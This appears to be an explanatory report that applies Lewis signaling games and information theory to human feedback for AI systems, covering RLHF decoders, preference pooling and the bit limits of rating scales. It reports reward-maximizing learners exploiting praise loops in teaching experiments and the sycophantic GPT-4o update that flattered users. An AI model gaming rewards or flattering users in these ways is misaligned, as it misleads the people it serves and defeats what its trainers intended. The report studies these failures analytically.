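# How much about human preferences a learned signaling convention can convey

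## Signaling games with a human preference as the hidden state

A signaling game is a model of communication in which one player knows something that another player needs in order to act well, and only a signal passes between them. The philosopher David Lewis introduced the simplest version in 1969 to analyze how words and other signals can have meaning by convention alone. Economists have since used signaling games to model job applicants and employers, and biologists have used them to model parents and offspring.

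The same structure fits people who train or use an AI system. They know what they want, but the system can't observe it directly and receives only a number, a rating, a choice between two answers or a sentence. How much of the preference this signal conveys depends on the code that connects the two sides. A code that both sides learn through use can turn out perfect, or it can settle into a form that loses part of the message every time.

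### Lewis's game and his idea of convention

The philosopher Brian Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, describes one round of the game. Nature, the game theorist's name for chance, picks a state. The sender observes the state and picks a signal. The receiver sees the signal but not the state, and picks an act. Exactly one act fits each state. If the receiver picks that act, both players earn the same payoff, usually 1, and otherwise both earn 0, so they have no conflict of interest. The signals have no meaning before play begins.

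Lepore and Stone, in *David Lewis on Convention*, explain the idea with Lewis's favorite example, the lanterns of Paul Revere's ride. The sexton of a Boston church can see whether British troops are coming by land or by sea. Revere has to organize the defense, but he can see only the church belfry. The sexton can hang one lantern for land and two for sea, provided Revere reads the signal the same way. The reverse code would work just as well, because nothing about lanterns favors either one. The defense fails only if the two men follow different codes.

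That freedom makes a code conventional, but Lewis's full definition of a convention requires more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) lists the conditions. A regularity in a population's behavior is a convention if everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions. Everyone must also prefer general conformity so long as nearly all the others conform. There must be a second regularity, incompatible with the first, that everyone would prefer to see followed if nearly all the others followed it. Finally, all these conditions must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows they hold, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

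Critics have attacked nearly every clause of Lewis's definition of convention. The philosopher Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members hold a religious belief that theirs is the only possible language. He argued that their language is still conventional, although they know of no alternative. The definition has to be relaxed in some such way for a code between a person and a machine anyway, since it is hard to say what it would mean to share common knowledge with software. Skyrms drops the requirements about the players' mental states and treats a convention as a stable pairing of the sender's rule for signaling with the receiver's rule for acting, where another pairing could have worked.

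A convention can exist without a whole society. *Convention for One* (2026) gives the example of Kate, who wakes at night, takes a pill and tips over the medicine bottle so that she will know in the morning that she has taken it. The earlier Kate is the sender and the later Kate is the receiver, and an upright bottle could have meant the same thing. If a person can have a private code with herself, she can also have one with a machine.

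Skyrms tests how arbitrary the codes in Lewis's game are by swapping the signals in the same way for both players, which leaves the payoffs of any pair of rules unchanged. A code is a signaling system if every state gets the act that fits it, and swapping the signals turns one signaling system into another. There are two signaling systems with two states and two signals, and Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues count six with three of each in *David Lewis in the Lab*.

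### A person as the sender

The game can be applied to human feedback by making the sender a person and the receiver a machine. The state is the person's preference, and the act is the machine's behavior. Both receive the payoff when the machine behaves as the person wanted. Lewis's setup allows this, and Skyrms notes that the state can be something in the sender's own mind, such as what she wants to communicate.

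The game also leaves open what kind of meaning the signal has. A single lantern can mean that the British are coming by land, or it can be an order to prepare the land defenses. Lepore and Stone consider it a weakness of Lewis's account that it cannot distinguish the two. This weakness matters little for feedback to a machine, because "I prefer A" and "do A" call for the same behavior.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a well-known game of this kind, in which a human and a robot have identical payoffs but only the human observes the parameters that fix the reward. The shared reward gives the human an incentive to teach and the robot an incentive to learn, without anyone writing those goals into the game. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) extends this to repeated rounds and gives both players rules for learning.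 In the 2016 game, each player watches the other's actions over many steps, so anything the human does may carry information. Lewis's game is simpler than either, with one signal and one act per round, which makes the code much easier to study.

The plain game also assumes that the sender knows the state, but people are often unsure what they want. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a range from stable preferences, through weak ones that depend on the context, to answers with no preference behind them. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) adds a stage to the model in which what people want passes through their own limited judgment before it becomes feedback. The plain game leaves out both problems. This is a large idealization, but it helps rule out rater confusion as the cause if part of the preference is lost even when the sender knows it perfectly.

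### Three preferences and three ratings

Suppose that a person using a writing assistant has one of three preferences. Under A she wants short answers, under B long answers that go step by step, and under C long answers with sources. The three are equally likely. She can press 1, 2 or 3, and the assistant can respond with behavior A, B or C, each of which satisfies only the preference with the same letter. The numbers are bare labels here, so a 3 is no better than a 1. (Real rating scales come with an order attached, which complicates matters.)

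Here are two codes that the pair might end up with.

| Preference | Signaling system: rating | Signaling system: behavior | Partial pooling: rating | Partial pooling: behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | A | 1 or 3 | A |
| B | 2 | B | 2 | B or C |
| C | 3 | C | 2 | B or C |
| Success rate | | 1 | | 2/3 |

Under the signaling system, each preference has its own rating and the assistant always responds correctly. The other code is partial pooling, in which the sender uses the same signal in some states but not all. A person who wants A presses 1 or 3, and the assistant responds to both with A. A person who wants B or C presses 2, and the assistant has to guess which.

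It makes no difference how the assistant guesses. Say it responds to a 2 with behavior B with probability *q*, and with C otherwise. Preference A comes up a third of the time and always succeeds, B succeeds with probability *q*, and C with probability 1 − *q*. The success rate is

1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × *q* + 1/3 × (1 − *q*) = 2/3,

whatever *q* is. How the person divides her presses between 1 and 3 drops out as well. Two thirds is still much better than full pooling, where she presses the same button whatever she wants and the assistant can do no better than 1/3.

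Three ratings are enough to separate three preferences, but the code in this example uses two of them for A. Ratings 1 and 3 are therefore synonyms (several signals for one state), which leaves rating 2 as a bottleneck signal (one signal for several states). A pair can get stuck with this code because neither side can raise the success rate by changing only its own half.

*Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game* (Barrett, 2006) reports this pattern. Whenever its simulated three-state game failed to approach a signaling system, it approached some relabeling of this pooling code. In one sample run of a million rounds, the sender in state A used one of the two synonyms about 56 percent of the time and the other nearly all the rest of the time. The receiver responded to the bottleneck signal with B about 62 percent of the time and with C about 38 percent. The overall success rate was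 0.66614.

### What it means to learn a code

Barrett's players learned by a simple procedure called urn learning. In the rating example, the person has one urn for each preference, and each urn starts with three balls marked 1, 2 and 3. The assistant has one urn for each rating, and each starts with three balls marked A, B and C. Suppose the person wants B. She draws a ball from her B urn, gets a 2, and presses 2. The assistant draws a ball from its urn for rating 2 and produces the behavior marked on it. If the behavior is B, each side puts its ball back and adds another with the same mark. If not, they just put the balls back. Over many rounds, the choices that have led to success become more likely, because the chance of making a choice is proportional to the reward it has brought so far.

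Skyrms also uses a version for whole populations, the replicator dynamics. The share *p* of players who follow a given strategy changes at the rate *p* × (*U* − *Ū*), where *U* is that strategy's average payoff and *Ū* is the average payoff across the population. A strategy spreads when it does better than average, either because its users have more offspring or because others copy them.

The players in both models don't have to understand the game or agree on anything. "Learned" means only that past success has shaped the two rules. This kind of learning sometimes produces a perfect code. Skyrms reports a proof that urn learning reaches a signaling system with probability one when there are two equally likely states, two signals and two acts. Barrett's pooling runs show that this is not guaranteed with three states.

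### The channels that carry real feedback

Outside the model, people have several kinds of signal. A trainer can give a system positive or negative numerical rewards as it acts. Star and thumb ratings score a finished output on a short fixed scale. In a pairwise comparison, the person sees two outputs for the same request and picks the better one. People can also use words, for anything from an instruction to a complaint. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier proposal that treats many of these alike, as a choice the person makes from a set of options. A person making such a choice is very close to Lewis's sender, and the options are the signals. A thumb button has two signals and a five-star scale has five, while the number of possible sentences has no obvious limit.

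The best-known use of such feedback is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes language models more helpful and less harmful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes three stages. Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers that people have written. Then people compare pairs of the model's answers, and the developers fit a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers one answer to another is σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the answers' scores and σ is a curve that converts any difference to a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a large lead for the first answer gives nearly 1. In the last stage, the developers train the language model to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for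 moving too far from its behavior at the start of this stage. Developers use a reward model partly because people could never score every answer themselves, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. They ask people for comparisons because the scores people give directly tend to be inconsistent.

In this signaling game, the people who compare answers are the senders, and their choices are the signals. The reward model is part of the decoder, which is the receiver's rule for turning a signal into a belief about the preference or into an act. The trained model's answers are the acts.

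### Noise, merged preferences and misreading

A preference can get lost on this route in three different ways, and they call for different remedies.

Noise is the most familiar problem. The person wants A and means to press 1, but hits another button because she is tired or in a hurry. If she slips in one press out of ten, the signaling system in the table succeeds 90 percent of the time instead of always. Repetition raises this to at least 97 percent if she rates three times, her slips are independent, and the assistant goes with the majority. Much work on RLHF treats bad feedback as this kind of noise. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the common assumption that there is a fixed preference and that disagreement among raters is noise around it, and explores the alternative that the raters' own condition shifts their answers.

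The pooling code merges preferences, so the assistant can't tell B from C even when nobody makes a mistake. The odds are even after one press of 2 and still even after three. Something similar can happen in a real comparison. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a collection of human judgments on chatbot answers. A person asked whether the chatbot knew who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma." Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources, and the person preferred that answer. The person would have made the same choice whether they cared about the right name, the fuller answer or the advice to check.

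In a misreading, the signal separates the preferences but the receiver applies the wrong code to it. Suppose the person presses 1 for A, 2 for B and 3 for C, but the assistant responds to 1 with B, 2 with C and 3 with A. Anyone who knew her code could read her preference from a single press, yet the assistant is wrong every time, which is worse than guessing. Skyrms uses this kind of case to show that a signal can be full of information that is never successfully transmitted. In Lewis's game such a mismatch should not last, because both players lose by it and either could gain by switching. It can last longer if the machine gets no feedback on its failures, or if the person cannot find out how it interprets her. *Communicating Robot Conventions through Shared Autonomy* (2022) starts from the second situation. A person with a joystick wants a robot to help her reach a notepad rather than a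 marker. She does not know which joystick movements the robot's convention assigns to the notepad, and the robot has the convention but is not told which object she wants.

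## Whether rewards and ratings are learned conventions

In the signaling game, a reward or a rating is a message whose meaning depends on a code, and the players learn that code by using it. Both assumptions may not hold for real rewards and ratings. A dog enjoys a biscuit whatever its owner meant by it, and standard reinforcement learning likewise treats every reward as something to collect. Developers also usually decide how a system will use ratings before anyone has given one.

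### Who can change the code

In Lewis's game, both players can change their rules. The same is true when a person revises how she signals while an assistant revises how it interprets her. In most RLHF, only the person can adapt, because the developers fix the decoder in advance. Neither side adapts when a company defines each point on a five-point scale, tells its raters to follow those definitions, and builds its software around them. Such a code is still conventional, since the scale could have run the other way, but nobody learned it by trial and error.

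A machine can learn a great deal and still have a fixed decoder. A robot that learns from rewards changes its behavior, but it always interprets a reward as something to get more of. Similarly, fitting an RLHF reward model to people's choices changes the scores it gives to answers, but the formula used for fitting assumes from the start that the chosen answer probably deserves the higher score.

When only the person can adapt, she can work around an assistant that misreads her ratings, but not one that merges two ratings and leaves a behavior she wants without a signal. Suppose the assistant responds to a rating of 1 with behavior B, to 2 with C and to 3 with A. A person who sees what it does can press 3 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. If the assistant instead responds to both 1 and 3 with A, and to 2 with B, no rating gets her C. Even the workaround for misreading depends on her seeing the results,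 and a rater who compares answers for a future training run can't see them, because the model that her choices will shape does not exist yet.

### Praise as a message

Psychologists have often assumed that people teach by using rewards to reinforce the right behavior, much as an experimenter trains a rat. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, compared this view with another, in which a reward is a message that the learner's last action was correct. The two views predict the same teaching if the task is to press a lever once, but different teaching if the learner can go back and earn the same reward again.

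In the main task, a dog on a screen starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three yard and should go up two tiles and then right two tiles to reach its house, avoiding the four garden tiles. Suppose the teacher gives 0.5 points of praise for every correct step and takes away 0.5 for every wrong one. Walking home takes four correct steps and earns 2 points. But the dog can also go up twice, right once, down twice through the garden, and left onto the path where it started. This loop has four correct steps and two wrong ones, so it earns 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 1 point. If the dog has ten steps, it can do one loop and then walk home, earning 3 points instead of 2. If it has no step limit and is patient enough, it earns the most by never going home.

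A learner that maximizes reward will exploit the loop. A learner that treats praise as a message uses it only to work out which behavior the teacher has in mind. In the model that Ho and colleagues use, it does this by Bayes' rule:

P(π | *h*) ∝ P(π) × P(*f*₁ | *s*₁, *a*₁, π) × P(*f*₂ | *s*₂, *a*₂, π) × …

Here π is a behavior the teacher might want, *h* is the history so far, and *f*₁ is the feedback the learner got for taking action *a*₁ on tile *s*₁. Once this learner knows the way home, it has no reason to go around again for more praise.

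The experiments tested whether people's feedback contains such loops. In the first, 39 people recruited online each judged 24 single steps by 24 different dogs, on a scale that ran from a mild electric shock through scolding, nothing and praise to treats. Thirty-six of them created at least one profitable loop, even allowing for each person's own view of how much praise makes up for a scolding. The six-step loop described above earned 1.20 points on average. In a follow-up with 80 people, the labels on the scale hardly mattered. Thirty-six of 40 people created a loop when the scale had only physical rewards and punishments, and 35 of 40 did when it had only spoken ones.

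Real trainers often phase out rewards as the learner improves, which would eventually stop the loop from earning a net reward. The second set of experiments therefore had people train one dog over several game days, with its improvement programmed in advance. After two days of perfect behavior, the dog walked the loop, and 37 teachers gave it an average of 0.67 points for doing so. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, an earlier report on this experiment, Ho, Littman and colleagues counted 24 of the 37 whose total reward for the loop was still positive. Another 41 teachers saw seven perfect days first. Their average for the loop was 0.19, statistically indistinguishable from zero, although they continued to praise correct steps. People therefore do phase out rewards for a successful learner, but slowly.

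The last experiments are the most relevant to machines because the learners actually responded to feedback. In three versions with 180 people each, participants taught one of six algorithms for ten game days. Four of the algorithms maximized reward and two treated feedback as a message. All six learned to stay on the path, but only the two that treated feedback as a message consistently went into the house. The others kept collecting praise outside. Simulated teachers had shown that suitable incentives could teach all six, so participants could have found feedback that worked for any of them. They also had a reason to look for it, since they expected a bonus if the learner did well on its own. Yet they did not cut the rewards for intermediate steps any further when the learner was exploiting those rewards.

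This counts against assuming that people will work out on their own how a fixed decoder interprets their feedback. The evidence is limited, because ten days of at most ten steps each allow no more than a hundred pieces of feedback, and the dogs and children were virtual. Over months of daily use, a person might well learn how her assistant uses praise.

The experiments also show that people don't all start with the same code. In the first, 15 of the 39 teachers praised correct steps and punished wrong ones. Another 16 praised the dog for stepping onto any path tile, even when it was walking away from the house. Praise for a backward step means "this tile is allowed" from the second group but would mean "this is the right move" from the first, so a decoder built for either group misinterprets the other's feedback.

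Learners also have a reason to treat praise as information. In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) give the example of a student whose mentor praises short, clear sentences. If the student only wanted the praise, he should stop writing that way after graduation, when the mentor no longer reads his work, but if he took the praise as information about good writing, he carries on.

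### Feedback depends on what the learner already does

Even if praise is a message, its meaning may vary. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), people trained a virtual dog for three rounds. In the first two rounds the dog behaved badly, tolerably or well, depending on the group. In the third round every dog had the same goal and took the same tolerable route, which avoided the forbidden tiles but was longer than necessary. People gave feedback on a scale from −50 to 50, with negative values for punishment and positive values for praise. The average feedback for the first step of this route was 9.8 if the dog had previously behaved badly, −18.3 if it had behaved tolerably and −10.8 if it had behaved well.

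MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback with a quantity called the advantage:

A(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*)

Q is the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*, and V is the total to expect if the learner acts as it usually does. The feedback is Q − V. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 1 and 2. If the learner nearly always takes the worst action, V is about 0 and the middle action gets feedback of about +1. If it nearly always takes the best, V is about 2 and the middle action gets about −1. A decoder that ignores the learner's habits will treat these signals as contradictory or noisy, but one that accounts for them can recover the same preference from both. In the signaling game, the signal depends on both the preference and the receiver's recent behavior, which the receiver knows.

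A trainer's silence can also be a signal. Peng, Loftin and colleagues (2015), in *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback*, point out that a trainer may withhold a reward to indicate failure or withhold a punishment to indicate that all is well. These two habits give silence opposite meanings, and either works if the learner knows which one the trainer uses. This is one of the clearest cases of convention in feedback. An algorithm that treats feedback as a number records a zero in both cases. Loftin et al. (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, built learners that take the trainer's strategy into account, and in user studies these learned a simple task faster than algorithms that treated feedback as numeric. A learner that infers a trainer's habits during training is one of the few machines in this report that adjust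 how they interpret signals.

A later experiment, reported in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), complicates the contrast between messages and incentives. People had to teach a dog on a row of four tiles to head for a door at the right end from every tile. The dog started next to the door, so they first had to lure it away and then reverse the lesson. Nearly 750 people each trained up to three dogs, with a limit of 40 steps per dog. They succeeded 47 to 51 percent of the time with reward-maximizing learners that ignored future rewards, but only 22 to 25 percent of the time with far-sighted ones, which fits the earlier results. However, with learners built to treat feedback as a message, people succeeded only 26 to 33 percent of the time.

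How quickly the learners forget probably explains this. Chuang and colleagues show that one of their two message-based learners differs from a reward maximizer that ignores the future only in the weight it gives to new feedback. This message-based learner averages all the feedback a step has received, whereas the most teachable learner gives 90 percent of the weight to the latest. After three full rewards for a step and then one full punishment, the averaging learner still values the step at (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5, while the most teachable learner values it at about −0.8. A teacher who needs to reverse a lesson will prefer the learner that forgets faster. People seem to expect a learner to apply each piece of feedback to the step it has just taken and to let new feedback override old. Teaching such a learner is still closer to giving instructions than to setting up incentives.

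All these experiments gave people a particular button or slider. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, asked what people would do without one. Thirty-four people, who needed no expertise to take part, watched six videos of robots at early, middle and late stages of learning. Three videos showed a cleaning robot and three showed an arm pushing a box of medication. After each video, participants wrote down how they would help. The researchers sorted the 204 answers into triggers, objectives, signals and strategies, a framework they call TOSS. The signals were evaluations, corrections, demonstrations, information about the task, and deliberately doing nothing. Some participants judged the robot against its own past performance ("the robots aim has improved a lot"), as the people who trained the virtual dog apparently did.

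Many answers went beyond sending a signal. Some participants proposed adding a sensor to the robot or changing its program, and others wanted to rearrange the task, for instance by using fewer vases. Hilpert and colleagues describe these people as engineers and designers, in contrast to coaches, who give feedback as the robot acts. The signaling game does not let the sender modify the receiver, so it describes only part of what teachers want to do. One weakness of the study is that participants could not intervene, so it records only what they believed they would do, and no robot had to interpret their signals.

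### When the decoder assumes the wrong kind of sender

A literal sender chooses an option because she likes it, while a pedagogic sender chooses one because her choice will be informative. Chuang and colleagues mention earlier work in which people demonstrating a task added steps it did not require. The human in the cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game has a reason to teach this way, and the robot has to guess whether she is doing so.

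Suppose a meal-planning assistant offers a new user a choice between a cheese omelette and a lentil stew, then plans a vegetarian or a vegan menu for the week. Three quarters of its users are vegetarians who want eggs and cheese on their menu, and the rest are vegans. A vegan always picks the lentils. A literal vegetarian likes both dishes equally and picks at random, but a pedagogic one picks the omelette because no vegan would.

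If the assistant assumes users are literal, it concludes that someone who picks the lentils is more likely to be vegetarian than vegan, since 3/4 × 1/2 is more than 1/4, so it plans a vegetarian menu for everyone. If it assumes users are pedagogic, it plans a vegan menu for anyone who picks the lentils. This gives the following success rates.

| | Assistant assumes literal users | Assistant assumes pedagogic users |
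|---|---|---|
| Users are literal | 3/4 | 5/8 |
| Users are pedagogic | 3/4 | 1 |

In the bottom left cell, the assistant fails only because it ignores that the users' choices reveal their diets perfectly. The result is worse in the top right cell, where the assistant reads a message into a choice that half the vegetarians made at random. With a mixed group, assuming that users are pedagogic is the better choice only if more than a third of them are. A cautious designer might therefore choose the literal decoder, which would give every vegan the wrong menu.

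### Teaching people the decoder's code

A developer who cannot find the right decoder can try to change how the senders signal. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with people comparing short stretches of a vehicle's route across a grid. Each move subtracted 1 point, each coin added 1 and reaching the destination added 50. Everyone learned these rules first, so the researchers knew the preference behind each choice.

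Even so, there are at least two sensible ways to use the rules to compare routes. Suppose a vehicle is five moves from its destination, and it loses a point for each move and gains one for each coin. On the first route it makes three moves away from the destination and picks up two coins, for a total of −1. On the second it makes three moves toward the destination, for a total of −3. The first route is better by partial return, which is the points earned along the stretch. The second is better by regret, which is the loss compared with the best possible play, because the vehicle can still finish with the maximum of 45 points, whereas after the first route it can reach at most 41. Most RLHF algorithms assume that people judge by partial return. If a person judges by regret, such an algorithm will treat her choice as evidence that she dislikes coins or likes something else about the second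 route.

The researchers tried showing people the relevant quantity on the screen, training them to use it, and changing only the question. The new questions were "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. The table gives each group's size and whether its choices moved toward the intended rule, compared with a control group.

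| Intervention | People with intervention / control | Toward partial return | Toward regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity on screen | 39 or 43 / 42 | Yes, *p* < 0.01 | Yes, *p* < 0.01 |
| Training | 10 / 10 | Yes, *p* < 0.01 | Yes, *p* < 0.01 |
| Training, then a different game | 10 / 10 | Yes, *p* < 0.01 | No clear difference |
| New question | 9 / 9 | Small shift, *p* < 0.05 | Slight shift, not significant |

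Showing people the quantity is only a proof of concept, because a developer who could compute it would already know the person's reward function. Training is practical, and it brought people's choices close to either rule. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that training in regret did not carry over to a new game because calculating regret had tired people out. They also note that, in the new game, untrained people's choices were already closer to regret than trained people's choices were to partial return. Changing the question takes the least effort and has the smallest effect. In a version of the game with random jumps, a question designed to move people toward a third rule moved them significantly toward regret instead.

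Getting people to follow the assumed rule usually improved the reward function the algorithm learned. However, training people to follow the partial return rule made it worse in the original game, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of identifying rewards under that rule. The groups in the practical experiments were also very small. For chatbots that give single answers, the difference between these rules mostly disappears, so the method matters more for long tasks.

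Unlike Lewis's players, these people learned the decoder's code from a tutorial or a hint in the question, and they received no reward for using it when the machine succeeded. Together with the dog experiments, this suggests that people can adopt a fixed decoder's code when someone explains it but are slow to discover it on their own.

### The thumbs-up in the GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the company's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward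 signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

A user who presses thumbs-up on a comforting answer probably means that she liked it. Training uses her rating to make the assistant give everyone more answers like it. Nobody has asked her whether she wants an assistant that always agrees with her, and she has no way of knowing that her rating might help produce one.

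Part of the trouble is that a thumbs-up can mean "this was right" or "this was pleasant." A decoder that allows for this ambiguity can still avoid reading too much into the signal. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 80 percent of sound answers and 70 percent of unsound but flattering ones. If an answer was equally likely to be either, one thumbs-up moves the odds that it was sound only from 1:1 to 8:7. Treating the thumbs-up as full approval adds an error of interpretation to the ambiguity. OpenAI accepted that it was "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly."

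OpenAI combined several changes and did not measure how much the thumbs contributed, so the case is less tidy than a theoretical model. Still, it shows how slowly a fixed decoder may change in practice. The developers can revise the decoder, and before the release they knew that some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. But small-scale trials suggested that users liked it, and OpenAI gave the users' response more weight.

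### Who sees whether the behavior fits

In urn learning, the assistant adds a ball after a success, so it must know when its behavior fits. This assumption is harder to justify for preferences than for lanterns. Revere and the sexton can both see whether the defense was in the right place, but only the person can see whether an answer satisfies her. The assistant finds out, if at all, through another signal, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. That signal needs a code too. If the two sides have to learn this second code, they need a third signal to learn it with, and so on. If they understand it from the start, we have assumed some of the communication that the theory is meant to explain.

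This objection is right that a machine cannot learn what a person means if every signal from her, including "yes" and "no," is meaningless to it. But the two need little shared understanding to start learning a code. In the rating example, a yes or no after each round is enough to run the urns, and the result can be a code with three distinct ratings. Once the code works, the person can stop answering yes or no.

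The yes or no does not have to be perfectly reliable either. If the person says yes to 90 percent of fitting behaviors and, by mistake, to 10 percent of the others, a fitting behavior is still nine times as likely to be reinforced. Systematic errors do more damage. If she says yes to 95 percent of flattering answers, whether or not they fit, a flattering answer is more likely to be reinforced than a fitting answer that does not flatter. The pair will then tend to learn a code for pleasing her, even though both follow the learning rule correctly.

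Some evidence of success comes from what people do rather than from ratings. A person may keep the code an assistant wrote, or start writing when a robot hands her the notepad. Under the replicator dynamics, no player even has to observe success, as long as successful rules spread. Developers select in a similar way when they keep the versions that people go on using. This selection favors whatever keeps people using the product, which may differ from what they want. The trial results that led OpenAI to release its update illustrate this risk.

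Whether the theory still applies depends on which of its results is in question. Limits on how much information a signal can carry come from the signals themselves, so they hold whether the code came from trial and error, a developer or a rulebook, and even if nobody observes success. For example, a single press of one of two buttons cannot distinguish three preferences.

Results about how players settle on a poor code apply most directly when both sides adapt, and then only to the extent that the machine's evidence of success tracks actual success. The trap in the pooling example exists because neither side can improve the code by changing alone. If the decoder is fixed, the person can find the best signals for it by trial and error, as long as she sees the results and keeps experimenting, but she can't convey a distinction that the decoder ignores. Whether it ignores a distinction depends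 on how the developers built and fitted it, so the theory of joint learning can't settle that question for most RLHF.

When raters follow written instructions, there is no learning to model. One can still ask whether the written code gives different preferences the same signal, and whether anyone would gain by departing from it, including a rater who misreports on purpose. Instructions also don't guarantee that everyone uses the same code. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which annotators had wide discretion in interpreting the principles they were supposed to apply, and often interpreted them differently. If raters fill such gaps by watching which of their judgments a supervisor accepts, they are learning a convention with the supervisor, not with the machine.

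## How many bits a preference signal can carry

Information theory, which the mathematician Claude Shannon founded in 1948, can be used to calculate, in bits, how far a signal falls short of conveying a preference. A reliable yes-or-no answer carries one bit if yes and no were equally likely beforehand, and less if one was more likely.

### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

Entropy is the uncertainty about the preference before any signal arrives. If U is the person's preference and *p*(*u*) is the probability of each possible preference *u*, the entropy is

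H(U) = −Σ *p*(*u*) log₂ *p*(*u*).

With M equally likely preferences, the uncertainty is log₂ M bits, so the writing assistant with three equally likely preferences starts with log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits.

Mutual information is the average reduction in this uncertainty once the assistant sees the signal Y:

I(U; Y) = H(U) − H(U | Y)

Here H(U | Y) is the entropy that remains after the signal, averaged over the signals. Under the signaling system no entropy remains, so a rating carries all 1.585 bits. Under the partial pooling code, a 1 or a 3 means the person wants A. A 2 comes up two thirds of the time and leaves B and C equally likely, which is one bit of uncertainty. On average 2/3 × 1 = 0.667 bits remain, so the code conveys 1.585 − 0.667 = 0.918 bits.

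Two buttons would work as well, with one for A and the other for B or C. No two-button code does better with these three preferences, so the pair gains nothing from a third button. If the person divides her presses for A evenly between buttons 1 and 3, the entropy of her presses rises to 1.252 bits, but 0.333 of those bits come from her arbitrary choice between two buttons that both mean A.

The 0.918 bits are an average over signals that carry very different amounts of information. Skyrms measures the information in a signal by how much it changes the probabilities. A rating of 1 raises the probability of A from 1/3 to 1, conveying log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. A rating of 2 raises the probabilities of B and C from 1/3 to 1/2, conveying log₂ 1.5 = 0.585 bits. At the start of urn learning, a press carries no information because every rating is equally likely whatever the person wants.

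A bit count also doesn't show which preferences a signal rules out. *The flow of information in signaling games* therefore defines the quantity of information in a signal separately from its informational content, which generalizes the philosopher's notion of a proposition. The content of a 2 is roughly "not A." A code that merged A with B instead would carry the same 0.918 bits but give different people the wrong answers.

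Channel capacity is the most mutual information that a channel can carry per use, whatever the probabilities of the inputs. With *k* signals it cannot exceed log₂ *k*. The proof is short, because mutual information is symmetric:

I(U; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | U) ≤ H(Y) ≤ log₂ *k*

The first inequality holds because entropy is never negative, and the second because the entropy of *k* signals is highest when all are equally likely. A thumbs-up/thumbs-down button and a choice between two answers each carry at most 1 bit, and the choice doesn't record how strongly the person prefers one answer. A five-star scale carries at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, and less if people can't use all five points consistently.

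### More bits, fewer successes

A code that carries more bits does not always serve people better. In Skyrms's case of perfect miscoordination, the ratings carry all 1.585 bits, yet the receiver always does the wrong thing. A bad decoder could explain that result, but even with the best possible decoder, one code can carry more bits than another and serve people less well.

Suppose an assistant has two buttons and its users have four possible preferences, with probabilities of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent. One code assigns the first two preferences to one button and the last two to the other. It carries 0.971 bits, and the assistant succeeds 50 percent of the time (30 + 20 percent), because it can satisfy only one preference per button. Another code assigns the first preference to one button and the remaining three to the other. It carries 0.881 bits, but the assistant succeeds 60 percent of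 the time (30 + 30 percent).

The success rate depends only on the most likely preference behind each signal, while the bit count also reflects how far the signal narrows down the others. That narrowing helps if another signal follows. With a second press, the first code can identify all four preferences, but the second code can raise success only to 80 percent, because one more press cannot separate the three preferences that code merged. A designer should count successes when acting on a single press, but has more reason to count bits when able to ask again.

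The number of signals also limits how often the assistant can succeed. With *M* equally likely preferences and *k* signals, it succeeds at most *k*/*M* of the time, because it can be right about only one preference per signal. For three states and two signals, this gives Skyrms's figure of 2/3.

### From values to judgment to feedback

In *The Alignment Bottleneck*, Wenjun Cao uses these quantities to limit how well any system can do with human feedback. The model is a chain with two stages:

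values → judgment → feedback

The system sees a person's feedback and the public context, such as the request, but not the judgment behind the feedback. Cognitive capacity is the most information about her values that her judgment can hold, and articulation capacity is the most information about her judgment that her feedback can express. Cao expects cognitive capacity to be the tighter limit in many cases, citing research on how people simplify decisions to save mental effort.

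The next step uses the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing a message cannot add information about its source. The feedback depends on the values only through the judgment, so

I(values; feedback) ≤ min{I(values; judgment), I(judgment; feedback)}.

Suppose a rater compares two long legal answers, and her judgment carries only 0.3 bits of information about what she would want if she fully understood them. A finer rating scale cannot increase that amount.

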